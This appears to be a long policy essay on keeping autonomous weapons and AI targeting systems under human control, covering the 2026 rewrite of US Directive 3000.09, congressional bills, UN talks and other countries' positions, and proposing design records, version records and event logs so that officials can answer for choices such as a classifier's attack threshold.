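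The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". For a weapon, the timing of that action is crucial. An operator who can stop a missile has control in this sense, but so might an analyst who studies past strikes and adjusts the software. A new directive could adopt this definition without giving anyone time to prevent a particular attack.

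The memorandum keeps commanders responsible for meeting their legal obligations. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's approval, an issue in the Anthropic dispute. It contains no requirements for displays.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary a week later. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on recommendations from decision-support systems, and whether the Pentagon had staff working on civilian harm from autonomous weapons. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an allied country would withdraw access to its bases.

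Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official and later co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, is less worried about the rewrite. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons because they are the ones who have to use them. That is a good reason to expect weapons that rarely fail their users, but it is less reassuring for civilians abroad, because a crew can consider a weapon reliable even if it wrongly attacks other people at a rate the crew accepts.

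An October Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows how reviews can change without a new directive. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk. They must document the reasons for any refusal and send them to a central task force, and legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewer has the necessary information. The announcement mentions no similar duty to explain an approval. The procedure therefore favours approval, because an official who doubts that operators can use a console safely has more paperwork to do than one who approves it. However, the memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, and drones over a base are an urgent danger.

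The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. If it gains authority to buy weapons, as planned, its officials may write many of the requirements that determine what future operators see.

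### A doctrine of monitoring

In April 2026, the Joint Staff made an unannounced revision to its doctrine for selecting and attacking targets. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that a person initiates actions in current systems. It anticipates a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that fast wars and advances by adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

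If the action is an attack, the passage describes a change from management by consent to management by exception. But "actions" could also include moving a drone or proposing a target, in which case a person would still decide whether to attack. The passage appears in a chapter about the future and does not approve any weapon.

According to the report, the doctrine recognises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The doctrine also contains new material on reducing civilian harm. The public cannot check how the two parts fit together because the newest public edition dates from 2018.

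The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. An official went further, telling NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The published directive does not require this, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further operator input. The department may follow a stricter practice than its policy requires, but it could abandon that practice without changing the policy.

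### Congress

Members of Congress have tried to put some of these rules into law, where a defense secretary could not rewrite them. The most important attempt is in the annual defense bill. As Liang reports, the version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and end an attack. The weapons would also need a fail-safe that allows manual control, "adequate" monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how they selected targets. The bill would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement.

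This would strengthen the directive's interface provisions. If a base is under attack and the crew wants to keep defending it, manual control is more useful than a procedure for deactivating the system. But someone would still have to decide which data are adequate. A battery's operators might have enough data to defend themselves but not enough to recognise an airliner.

The committee based its text largely on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill sorts weapons into two levels according to the risk to human life if they "fail to act as designed". Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk, while Level 2 weapons pose moderate to high risk. This usefully focuses attention on the most dangerous systems. But a test based on malfunctions could miss the danger of a weapon that waits only three seconds for an answer before firing, because if its designers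 chose that delay, the weapon is acting as designed.

The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026) applies its design rules to AI weapon systems that prioritise or recommend targets as well as those that attack them, so it would cover some decision-support systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), proposed by three members from both parties, would require commanders, for the first five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Missile defence would be exempt, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The House bill would also require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising the use of force.

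Checking a target against a second source would catch many errors specific to the software, such as an ambulance labelled as a truck. It might not have prevented the attack on the school in Minab. If officials are right about the cause, a commander who checked Maven's target against the military's own database would have found the same outdated record. The bill would work better if it also required the second source to be recent and independent of the first.

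None of these proposals is law yet. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. It tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but it is less specific and gives the department more discretion. The Senate's version stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one before 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats will then control both houses, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so much of the text could return.

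### Legal review and the interface

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policies. For weapons that go to the three officials, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

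Article 36 does not mention interfaces, prescribe how to carry out a review, or require states to publish the results. It covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and the ICRC's guide to legal reviews advises states to consider a weapon together with how they intend to use it. A review could therefore be too narrow if it examined only what the munition does, such as whether it causes unnecessary suffering. If a weapon can be used lawfully only when an operator performs a certain task, a reviewer needs to know whether the operator can perform it.

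Suppose a reviewer finds a weapon lawful to use near villages on condition that its operator cancels the attack if civilians appear. In tests, trained operators take eight seconds to notice civilians and press the cancel button, but the weapon strikes six seconds after it displays the target, so most operators could not meet the condition. A reviewer would need the results of the operator tests, not just the munition's specifications, to discover this.

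Even a thorough review covers only legality. Two displays might both allow lawful use even if operators misidentify twice as many vehicles with one as with the other. The duty to take feasible precautions may favour the better display, but reviewers who consider only whether the weapon is prohibited can approve either.

States can also dispute whether decision-support software that only recommends targets is a weapon, means or method of warfare. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would make it harder to avoid review by buying the software separately from the missile. But the definition would need limits, since a map or a weather forecast can also affect which target a commander chooses.

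### Britain, Australia and China

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on AI in general. The Cove quotes its standard as "appropriate human oversight". JSP 936 also requires the different parts of the ministry to have senior officers responsible for AI, so an engineer who is unsure about a default setting has someone to ask.

The policy behind JSP 936, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Such involvement may mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry considers constant supervision an unnecessary constraint in some situations, such as when a ship must shoot down a hypersonic missile faster than a person could react. British policy therefore permits both a console with a consent button and a weapon with no live operator,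 depending on the circumstances. NATO's principles are similarly flexible, requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

Australia treats control as spread over a weapon's whole life, from legal reviews and testing to training and rules of engagement. The risk is that people at each stage rely on another stage to catch mistakes. For example, designers may expect training to make up for a confusing display, while instructors assume that testers have approved it.

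In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed a sharper distinction between "unacceptable" and acceptable autonomous weapons. Under the proposal, unacceptable weapons are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be terminated once activated, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to expand their abilities beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

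As written, China's requirement that people can suspend a weapon at any time is stricter than the British position, which accepts limits set in advance. But if a weapon is unacceptable only when it has all five characteristics in China's paper, the category is very narrow, and a manufacturer could avoid it by adding a stop button. The paper does not specify what the person with the button must be able to see, and a supervisor who cannot recognise a mistake will seldom know when to stop the weapon.

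### The UN talks

States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. One is that interaction between people and machines should ensure that a weapon's use complies with international law. This interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of the weapon's life, and its quality and extent should depend on factors including the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Other principles require people to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and call for risk assessments during design.

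Under the principles, control can begin during design, but they contain nothing as specific as the American requirement for feedback on system status. They could be satisfied by an operator who approves each target or by a commander who sets limits and then stops supervising the weapon.

In 2023 the expert group negotiating under the convention agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. States should also train and instruct operators. These measures reduce how much an operator has to judge, which may protect civilians better than an improved display. Each state still chooses the threshold, the categories and the default.

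A separate political declaration that the United States launched the same year addresses operators more directly. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it relies on training to address automation bias, which also depends on design.

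Recent drafts of the UN text have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American preference for "judgment" with other states' preference for "control". It does not settle whether an operator must approve each attack, how much information the operator needs or how long a person should have to decide. Negotiators have also dropped a proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, so more would depend on an operator's ability to judge how a truck or a building is being used.

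On 21 November 2026, states agreed to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's report, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts have two years to draft a text, but states have not decided whether it will be binding. The agreement does not require any government to change its operator consoles in the meantime.

Supporters of a treaty include Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan, the ICRC and the UN secretary-general. They argue that national policies are too vague and too easy for a government to change, and the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 supports the second point. According to The Cove, 42 states, not including Australia, backed a joint statement in September 2025 that advocated "meaningful human control".

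Russia, the United States and Israel oppose binding rules, and the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. India has argued that a treaty would be premature. Opponents claim that existing law is enough, but their strongest practical argument is that detailed rules could become outdated or prohibit defensive systems that save lives. For example, a rule giving every operator at least 30 seconds to decide would make some missile defences useless.

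That argument works against fixed numbers, but a binding rule could require a state to test whether operators can detect errors in the time its weapon allows, and to restrict the weapon if they cannot. The time could then differ between a ship's missile defence and a drone searching for trucks. Opponents could still object that other states might not test honestly, and that verifying the tests would mean opening secret consoles to inspection. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of the states opposed to binding rules can block a treaty there.

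## Recording the choices so that someone can answer for them

If a treaty required states to test whether operators can catch a weapon's errors, inspectors would need to know which settings a state had tested and who had approved them. A ministry investigating its own mistakes needs the same information.

Verdiesen uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which is narrower than the word's frequent use as praise for open government. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, an engineer who explains a threshold in a memo that nobody reads is not accountable, and neither is a minister who answers questions from people who can do nothing about the answers.

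The forum depends on who is answering. For the choice of a weapon's threshold, a minister might answer to parliament, a commander to a court, a ministry to its auditors and an engineer to a professional body. But Udo Pesch, whom Verdiesen cites, argues that engineers have no clearly defined body to answer to and rely on codes of conduct that are often too weak to regulate them. A company might also answer to campaigners and the public, though Bovens doubts that this is full accountability, because the public cannot impose a formal sanction.

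Military law does not fill this gap. Under command responsibility, superiors can be held responsible for crimes by people under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But a contractor's engineer is not the commander's subordinate, and choosing a poor threshold is not usually a crime.

Accountability is also different from blame. Blame is appropriate only if a person was capable of acting responsibly, helped to cause the outcome and did something wrong. A person can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. An official who approved a reasonable threshold should still have to explain it after a wrongful strike, even if the inquiry finds no fault.

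### Three records

An investigator needs three kinds of record:

- **A design record** explains why someone made a choice, which alternatives they considered and who approved it.
- **A version record** identifies the software, settings and data that a particular unit was using on a particular day.
- **An event log** shows what the system detected and displayed, and what the operator did.

Event logs get the most attention because they resemble an aircraft's flight recorder, but a log alone cannot show that someone set a threshold badly. Suppose a decision-support system gives a vehicle a score of 0.83 and recommends it as a target, and the operator confirms. The log shows that the score was above the threshold of 0.80, so the software worked as configured, but any threshold up to 0.83 would have produced the same recommendation. The log does not record whether a minister chose 0.80 after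 weighing the possible errors or an engineer chose it to pass an acceptance test.

Collecting thousands of log entries would help only partly. If investigators could establish what each vehicle really was, they could calculate the system's error rate, but they would still not know what rate anyone had considered acceptable. The log may also omit vehicles that scored too low to appear on the screen.

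Defaults raise the same problem. A log might record that a weapon fired after eight seconds without an answer, but not that a tester had wanted it to hold fire in that situation and a manager had overruled the tester.

Designers also choose what a log keeps. In a chapter on the command of autonomous weapons, Devitt suggests that a logbook could condense uneventful periods and draw a person's attention to changes or ambiguities. This would help a supervisor follow a long patrol, but it could hinder an investigator, because software that failed to detect an ambulance would not mark that moment as important. The system should therefore also keep the original sensor data from around each attack.

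### What existing tools record

The most detailed tool for recording reasons is IEEE 7000, the engineering standard that the FCAS working group considered. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how it works. A project team and a wide group of stakeholders answer three questions:

1. What benefits and harms would follow if people used the system on a large scale?
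2. How would it affect the character of the people involved over the long term?
3. Which of the team's own principles are at stake and worth preserving in society?

The team groups the answers into "core values", which the organisation's leaders and stakeholder representatives rank. The team then turns each value into requirements, much as in van de Poel's hierarchy, and records these in the Value Register, from which engineers derive the technical specifications.

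In three case studies, each stakeholder named an average of 16 to 19 values. Students who examined a telemedicine company found 54 ways its platform might harm values and 63 ways it might promote them. These counts are good evidence that the questions bring up many concerns, but they do not show that the resulting products are better. Spiekermann was also vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

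The method has a particular weakness when applied to weapons, because it ranks core values instead of trading them off. A ministry could rank civilian protection above the safety of its own troops, but an engineer could not calculate a threshold from that ranking. Taken literally, the ranking might require the weapon never to fire. The register would also need to state how much worse one error is than the other. However, one of the standard's ranking criteria, that leaders must be able to accept responsibility for the priorities they choose, would help with accountability.

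IEEE (2021) lists the 2021 edition of the standard as active and the most recent. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international version of the same text, using it is "wholly voluntary".

A companion standard, IEEE 7001, sets separate scales of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. At level 3, for example, users can ask the system to explain what it has just done, and at level 4 they can also ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The separate scales suit weapons, because a ministry could demand a high level for investigators and a lower one for the public. But a system could explain that it attacked because a score exceeded 0.80 even if nobody could explain why that threshold was chosen.

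*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 technical report from Australia's defence science agency, offers more practical forms. Its risk matrix lists an action, a deadline and a responsible person for each ethical problem. For the riskiest projects, it proposes a legal and ethical plan that the contractor prepares and updates. These forms make it harder to leave a known problem with no one responsible for it. The report was advisory and did not set official policy.

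The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, released in November 2023, draws partly on IEEE 7000. It gives project teams questions to answer from planning through monitoring and includes a step for logging decisions so that others can trace them. The toolkit is guidance, and the Government Accountability Office's survey of AI projects suggests that guidance is not always written into contracts.

An assurance case is an argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For instance, the claim that operators can stop a wrongful attack near a village might depend on their noticing civilians within four seconds, which a test with 30 operators might support. Laying out the argument this way makes missing evidence easier to spot. Engineers have long used assurance cases for safety, and IEEE 7000 has an annex on a similar "case for ethics".

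The newest of these tools, DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), is a binding instruction from the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name. It took effect on 8 September and requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. It also requires a verifiable history of how a team built each piece of software, with cryptographic evidence that nobody has tampered with it. For every "AI-enabled capability", the department's components must define performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and monitor them in use.

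These rules could make version records much better, but neither the provisions on AI nor those on build history require anyone to record why a benchmark or threshold is acceptable. The stated purpose of the rule on models and datasets is to make "AI-driven components" traceable. But because the rule is in a section about using AI to develop software, a contractor might argue that it does not cover all the data used to train a weapon's classifier.

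| Tool | Status | Reasons for a choice | Fielded version | Events in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Active voluntary standard | Yes, but it ranks values without trading them off | No | No |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 | Only partly | Only partly | Yes, at the higher levels for investigators |
| Australian method | Advice from 2021 | Yes, for the risks a team identifies | Only partly | No |
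| US Responsible AI Toolkit | Guidance from 2023 | Yes, if teams complete it | Only partly | Through monitoring |
| Assurance case | Established engineering practice | Yes, as an argument for approval | Only if the authors keep it up to date | Only as evidence |
| Pentagon software instruction | In force since September 2026 | No | Yes | Performance monitoring, not operators' decisions |

### A design record for one threshold

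None of these tools alone would give an investigator everything needed to judge a threshold, but a ministry could combine parts of them. In the invented record below, an autonomous loitering munition searches for truck-mounted missile launchers. Testers ran its software on recordings of 1,000 launchers and 9,000 other vehicles.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Attack a vehicle only if the estimated probability that it is a launcher is at least 0.95 |
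| Alternatives | 0.90: would attack 910 launchers and 17 other vehicles. 0.95: 820 and 10. 0.99: 600 and 3 |
| Reasons | A wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed launcher, because other defences can stop most of the missiles from a launcher that escapes |
| People consulted | Two commanders, a legal adviser, the test director and a civilian advocate |
| Dissent | One commander wanted 0.90 to protect troops. The civilian advocate wanted 0.99 because the recordings included only six trucks carrying long pipes, which farmers in many regions use for irrigation |
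| Reply to dissent | The weapon may not search farmland until testers have more recordings |
| Approver | A named senior official, with authority from the minister |
| Evidence | The test report, the recordings and a study of how well the scores match real probabilities |
| Conditions for review | Any retraining, new sensor or new region, any wrongful strike, and otherwise every 12 months |
| Software | Classifier 4.2, with a digital fingerprint of the software and its settings |

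A reader can check the reasoning. If a missed launcher counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful strike as 19, the total harm in the test is 90 + (17 × 19) = 413 units at 0.90, 370 at 0.95 and 457 at 0.99. The official therefore chose the option with the least total harm under the stated ratio. Someone who thinks a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad would prefer 0.99. The record does not prove that 19 is right, but critics can see from it that the choice depends on that number.

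The dissent is as important as the approval because it shows that the official knew about a gap in the evidence and relied on a restriction, not the threshold, to deal with it. If the restriction fails, the reason for accepting 0.95 no longer holds.

### Tracing a wrongful strike

Suppose the munition destroys a farm truck carrying irrigation pipes and kills the driver and two passengers. The event log shows that the truck scored 0.96 and that the weapon was inside its permitted area. The supervisor had nine seconds to abort and did not. An inquiry that stopped here would probably conclude that the weapon had worked and the supervisor had been too slow.

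The version record shows that the unit was using classifier 4.3, installed five weeks earlier. The contractor had retrained the software to recognise launchers under tarpaulins and considered the update routine because overall accuracy had improved. The design record covers only version 4.2 and requires a review after any retraining, but nobody carried one out.

The investigators then run both versions on the stored video. Version 4.2 scores the truck at 0.91, which would have prevented the attack, so the update made a difference. If version 4.2 had also scored it at 0.96, they would have paid more attention to the original tests.

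The design record also prohibits searching farmland, yet the commander sent the weapon to a valley full of fields. The handbook issued to the unit did not mention the restriction. Several people now have something to explain, and not all of it concerns the last nine seconds:

- The contractor has to explain to the ministry why it released version 4.3 without a review. The ministry could withhold payment.
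- The head of the weapons programme has to explain to the minister why the restriction was missing from the handbook.
- The approving official has to explain to a legislative committee why a restriction was an adequate answer to the civilian advocate.
- The commander has to explain to a military inquiry what checks preceded the attack.
- The supervisor has to explain what was visible on the screen and why they did not abort.

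The records are not enough to determine who is guilty, because the commander may have had other reasons to expect farm traffic, and the supervisor may have ignored a clear picture of the pipes.

Investigators might also find that everyone followed the approved procedure, in which case the strike could be one of the errors that the official had knowingly accepted. In the tests, 10 of the 830 vehicles (about 1.2%) that the weapon would have attacked at 0.95 were not launchers. The deaths would be no less serious, but the families could learn that the cause was an accepted risk instead of a malfunction, and legislators could ask whether the government should have accepted that risk.

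### Oversight before, during and after an attack

Someone also needs the power to demand these records. Verdiesen, working with Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, developed a framework for finding where that oversight is missing. It divides oversight into three layers. The technical layer concerns the weapon itself, the socio-technical layer concerns the people who use it, and the governance layer concerns the institutions that supervise them. Each layer covers the time before, during and after a weapon's use, which gives nine blocks. Verdiesen filled them with controls that the Dutch armed forces already use:

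| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Review for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller, who directs air strikes | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Feedback inside some guided weapons | Assessment of the damage |

When nobody can stop an autonomous weapon after launch, the controls in two of the middle blocks are missing or inadequate. No person controls the weapon's individual actions, and no independent institution monitors it while it operates. The armed forces run the targeting process themselves, so it does not fill the governance gap.

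The framework also helps explain why a record may be useless. Verdiesen calls it a technical accountability gap when the system does not store the reason for an action. If the system does store the reason but operators lack the skill to interpret it, the gap is socio-technical. If operators could explain it but no institution makes them, the gap is in governance. Each gap needs a different remedy, so buying a better data recorder will not help a country that has no one to examine the data.

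After each use of a weapon, the Dutch military police pass the after-action report to public prosecutors, who can hold those involved to account. But its lessons do not always reach the people who write the next mandate, because the Netherlands carries out the review while the United Nations or NATO issues the mandate. The existing controls also begin with the mission, so none of them covers a threshold that a contractor chose years earlier. To cover such choices, a design record would have to be added to the "before" column of these controls.

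Verdiesen discussed the framework with academic, military and industry experts but acknowledges that researchers still need to validate it systematically. The framework is most convincing as a checklist for finding gaps, but it does not show how an independent body could supervise a weapon that acts within seconds. Such a body could realistically watch for patterns, such as a sudden fall in the number of aborted attacks, but could not judge each attack as it happens.

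### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes deliberating more before an autonomous weapon is used. The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which people state what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", people with command authority would specify what an autonomous weapon may do in situations that develop too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow.

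Before signing a form, the decision-makers would have to work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers could slow down a simulated missile defence to let them examine each decision, or speed up a months-long underwater patrol to bring its important moments close together. After an incident, legal reviewers could compare the weapon's actions with what the directive had authorised.

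A directive of this kind would usefully complement the design record. The record would give the reasons for the 0.95 threshold, and the directive would show that a commander had understood the consequences and accepted them for a particular operation. Devitt proposes only a method and does not specify the legal or ethical limits a directive should contain. The directive also might not explain behaviour that nobody foresaw.

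A deeper weakness of the medical comparison is that patients who write directives decide what may happen to their own bodies, whereas a commander authorises risks to other people. A directive can therefore establish the commander's responsibility, but it cannot substitute for the consent of the people at risk.

### The moral crumple zone

When records of design choices are missing, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control.

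The reprimand that an Army board recommended after Patriot shot down the F/A-18 fits this pattern, because it concerned the last moments of a failure that began with earlier choices about automation and training. But not every blamed operator is a crumple zone, since one who had a clear picture, enough time and a working abort button may deserve the blame.

*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Kevin Jon Heller, argues that errors with autonomous weapons are likely to result from a series of linked mistakes by people and machines. That describes the invented farm truck strike better than "operator error" does. Accountability should therefore cover the whole system of people and technology. But if responsibility belongs to a whole system, each person can blame someone else. Recording who approved each decision, and when, makes that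 harder.

### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to calculate how much an operator contributes to what a system does. Their measure uses entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. If an outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy of a choice *X* is:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

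Entropy is zero if an operator always does the same thing, and one if the operator is equally likely to attack or hold fire. In their example of a weapon whose operator has the final decision, *X* is the operator's choice and *Y* is the computer's classification. The operator's responsibility is:

*Resp* = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the operator's choice that remains once we know what the computer recommended. If the operator always follows the computer, no uncertainty remains and the fraction is 0. If the operator's choices are statistically independent of the computer's recommendations, the fraction is 1.

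Suppose the computer examines 100 objects and marks 20 as targets, and the operator never attacks an unmarked object. An operator who approves all 20 has a responsibility of 0. One who rejects four attacks the other 16 and has a responsibility of 0.144 / 0.634, or about 23%. One who rejects ten has a responsibility of 0.200 / 0.469, or about 43%.

Douer and Meyer also predicted what a perfectly rational operator would do, given how well the operator and the computer could each tell targets from other objects. If both valued the outcomes in the same way, the operator's responsibility fell below 20% when the computer was more than twice as good at this, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. The operator could always overrule the computer, but seldom had a good reason to.

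The result changed if the operator and the designers weighed errors differently. When the computer was three times as good, the operator's responsibility was under 10% if their standards were similar, but 40% to 50% if they differed by more than a factor of ten. A rational operator relies less on a machine designed around different priorities. This is a practical reason to tell operators the cost ratio in a design record, since otherwise they cannot know whether the designers' priorities match their own.

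*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested the predictions by having participants classify items with help from systems of varying quality. The predictions correlated strongly with how much the participants contributed and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had a very good system. They relied on it less than they should have and took on more responsibility than was optimal. This is the opposite of automation bias, so designers cannot assume that people will always trust a machine too much.

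The measure is useful for comparing two designs before anyone builds them. If a ministry promises that humans will remain in control, but the predicted responsibility of its operators is 3%, the promise needs another look. It has several limits as evidence about an actual strike:

- It gives an average over many decisions, so it cannot show how much an operator contributed to one particular death.
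- It ignores time. In the model, an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto attacks may have the same responsibility, although a veto is worth little if the operator has two seconds to use it.
- It assumes that the people, the software and the surroundings do not change, which is seldom true in war.
- It does not measure whether the operator was right. Someone who rejected ten of the 20 marked objects by tossing a coin could also score 43%.

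The score also measures causal responsibility, which differs from moral or legal responsibility. An operator who never checked anything would score 0, but might deserve blame for not checking. A court should therefore not treat a score of 23% as 23% of the blame.

### Secrecy

Detailed records would contain some information that governments have good reason to keep from an enemy. The Pentagon's software instruction treats design documents with a specific military application as controlled technical information, which the department must protect even if unclassified.

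But secrecy can also prevent any forum from holding people to account. Verdiesen cites Philip Alston's 2010 UN report on targeted killings, which described an "accountability vacuum". States had not disclosed what safeguards they used or how they investigated wrongful killings, so outsiders could not verify that the killings were lawful.

Private review by legislators and limited disclosure to the public still leave out courts and the people harmed, so access to a record needs more than two levels:

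| Who | What they could see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and a legislative committee | The full design record, version record and event log, including the dissent | Security clearance, a secure site and the power to demand missing documents |
| Courts | Everything relevant to the case | Closed hearings where necessary, with a judge deciding what the parties may see |
| People harmed and their representatives | What happened, which office approved the setting and whether the unit followed its conditions | A written explanation and a way to challenge it |
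| The public | The general standard of certainty, the approving office, and the number of reviews and unresolved objections | Regular publication |

This arrangement works only if someone outside the weapons programme controls access. If the ministry can decide that an embarrassing dissent is too secret for inspectors, the first row of the table is worthless. Even independent inspectors may become too close to the people they inspect, and outsiders would have to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence. This will often be unsatisfactory for foreign victims, but it is better than if no one with access investigated on their behalf.

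### Paperwork that protects its authors

Officials may write records to defend themselves rather than to explain their choices. They can list every conceivable risk so that no accident looks unforeseen, or use phrases such as "acceptable in context" that nobody can disprove.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was supposed to identify such dangers. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had largely become paperwork.

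A design record can make such evasion harder. It should include testable predictions, for example that no more than 2% of the weapon's attacks will hit something other than a launcher. People who disagree with a choice should write their own objections, so that the approver cannot soften them. A secure system should date each entry and preserve earlier versions. Ministries can limit full records to choices that shift risk to other people, because officials who have to justify every minor choice, such as a font size, will soon start copying old answers.

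People also write defensively because they fear punishment. Civil aviation reduces this problem by separating accident investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents, from proceedings that assign blame. Armed forces could do the same for honest mistakes, while still allowing prosecutors to investigate crimes. The protection should not cover people who falsify or destroy records.

### Records without consequences

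A complete record may change nothing if nobody can act on it. More documentation could even make matters worse by giving the public the impression that someone is checking.

The consequence need not be a criminal penalty. A forum could suspend a weapon, require a new threshold, recommend compensation, stop payments to a contractor or remove an official's authority to approve weapons. These measures are particularly useful when several people made small mistakes and none of them committed a crime.

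Better records cannot settle the political question of whether governments will create such forums. Records still have some value without them, because a later government, court or parliament may have powers that nobody uses today. Investigators can reopen an old case if the evidence exists, but the reasons for a choice will be missing unless someone wrote them down.

### Software that changes every week

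Engineers may object that software now changes too quickly for this kind of record. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examine whether the Pentagon's purchasing procedures can keep up with AI systems, which depend on changing data and models. Five people meeting for two hours after every weekly update to review one threshold would spend 520 person-hours a year.

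Much of the work can be automated. In its instruction, the Pentagon already expects software pipelines to generate machine-readable evidence of what each version contains. The same pipeline could run every new version on the 10,000 recordings from the invented example. If the software would attack more than ten other vehicles, or fewer than 820 launchers, the pipeline would block the release until the approving official had looked at it. An update that stayed within those limits, such as a spelling correction, would pass without a meeting.

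Developers could learn to pass a fixed test without improving the weapon, so testers would need to keep some recordings secret and replace them regularly. An automatic test also detects only problems that appear in its recordings. Version 4.3 could have passed easily, because only six of the recordings showed trucks carrying pipes. A person still has to review any retraining that changes what the software recognises, and any move to a place where the traffic looks different from the traffic in the recordings.
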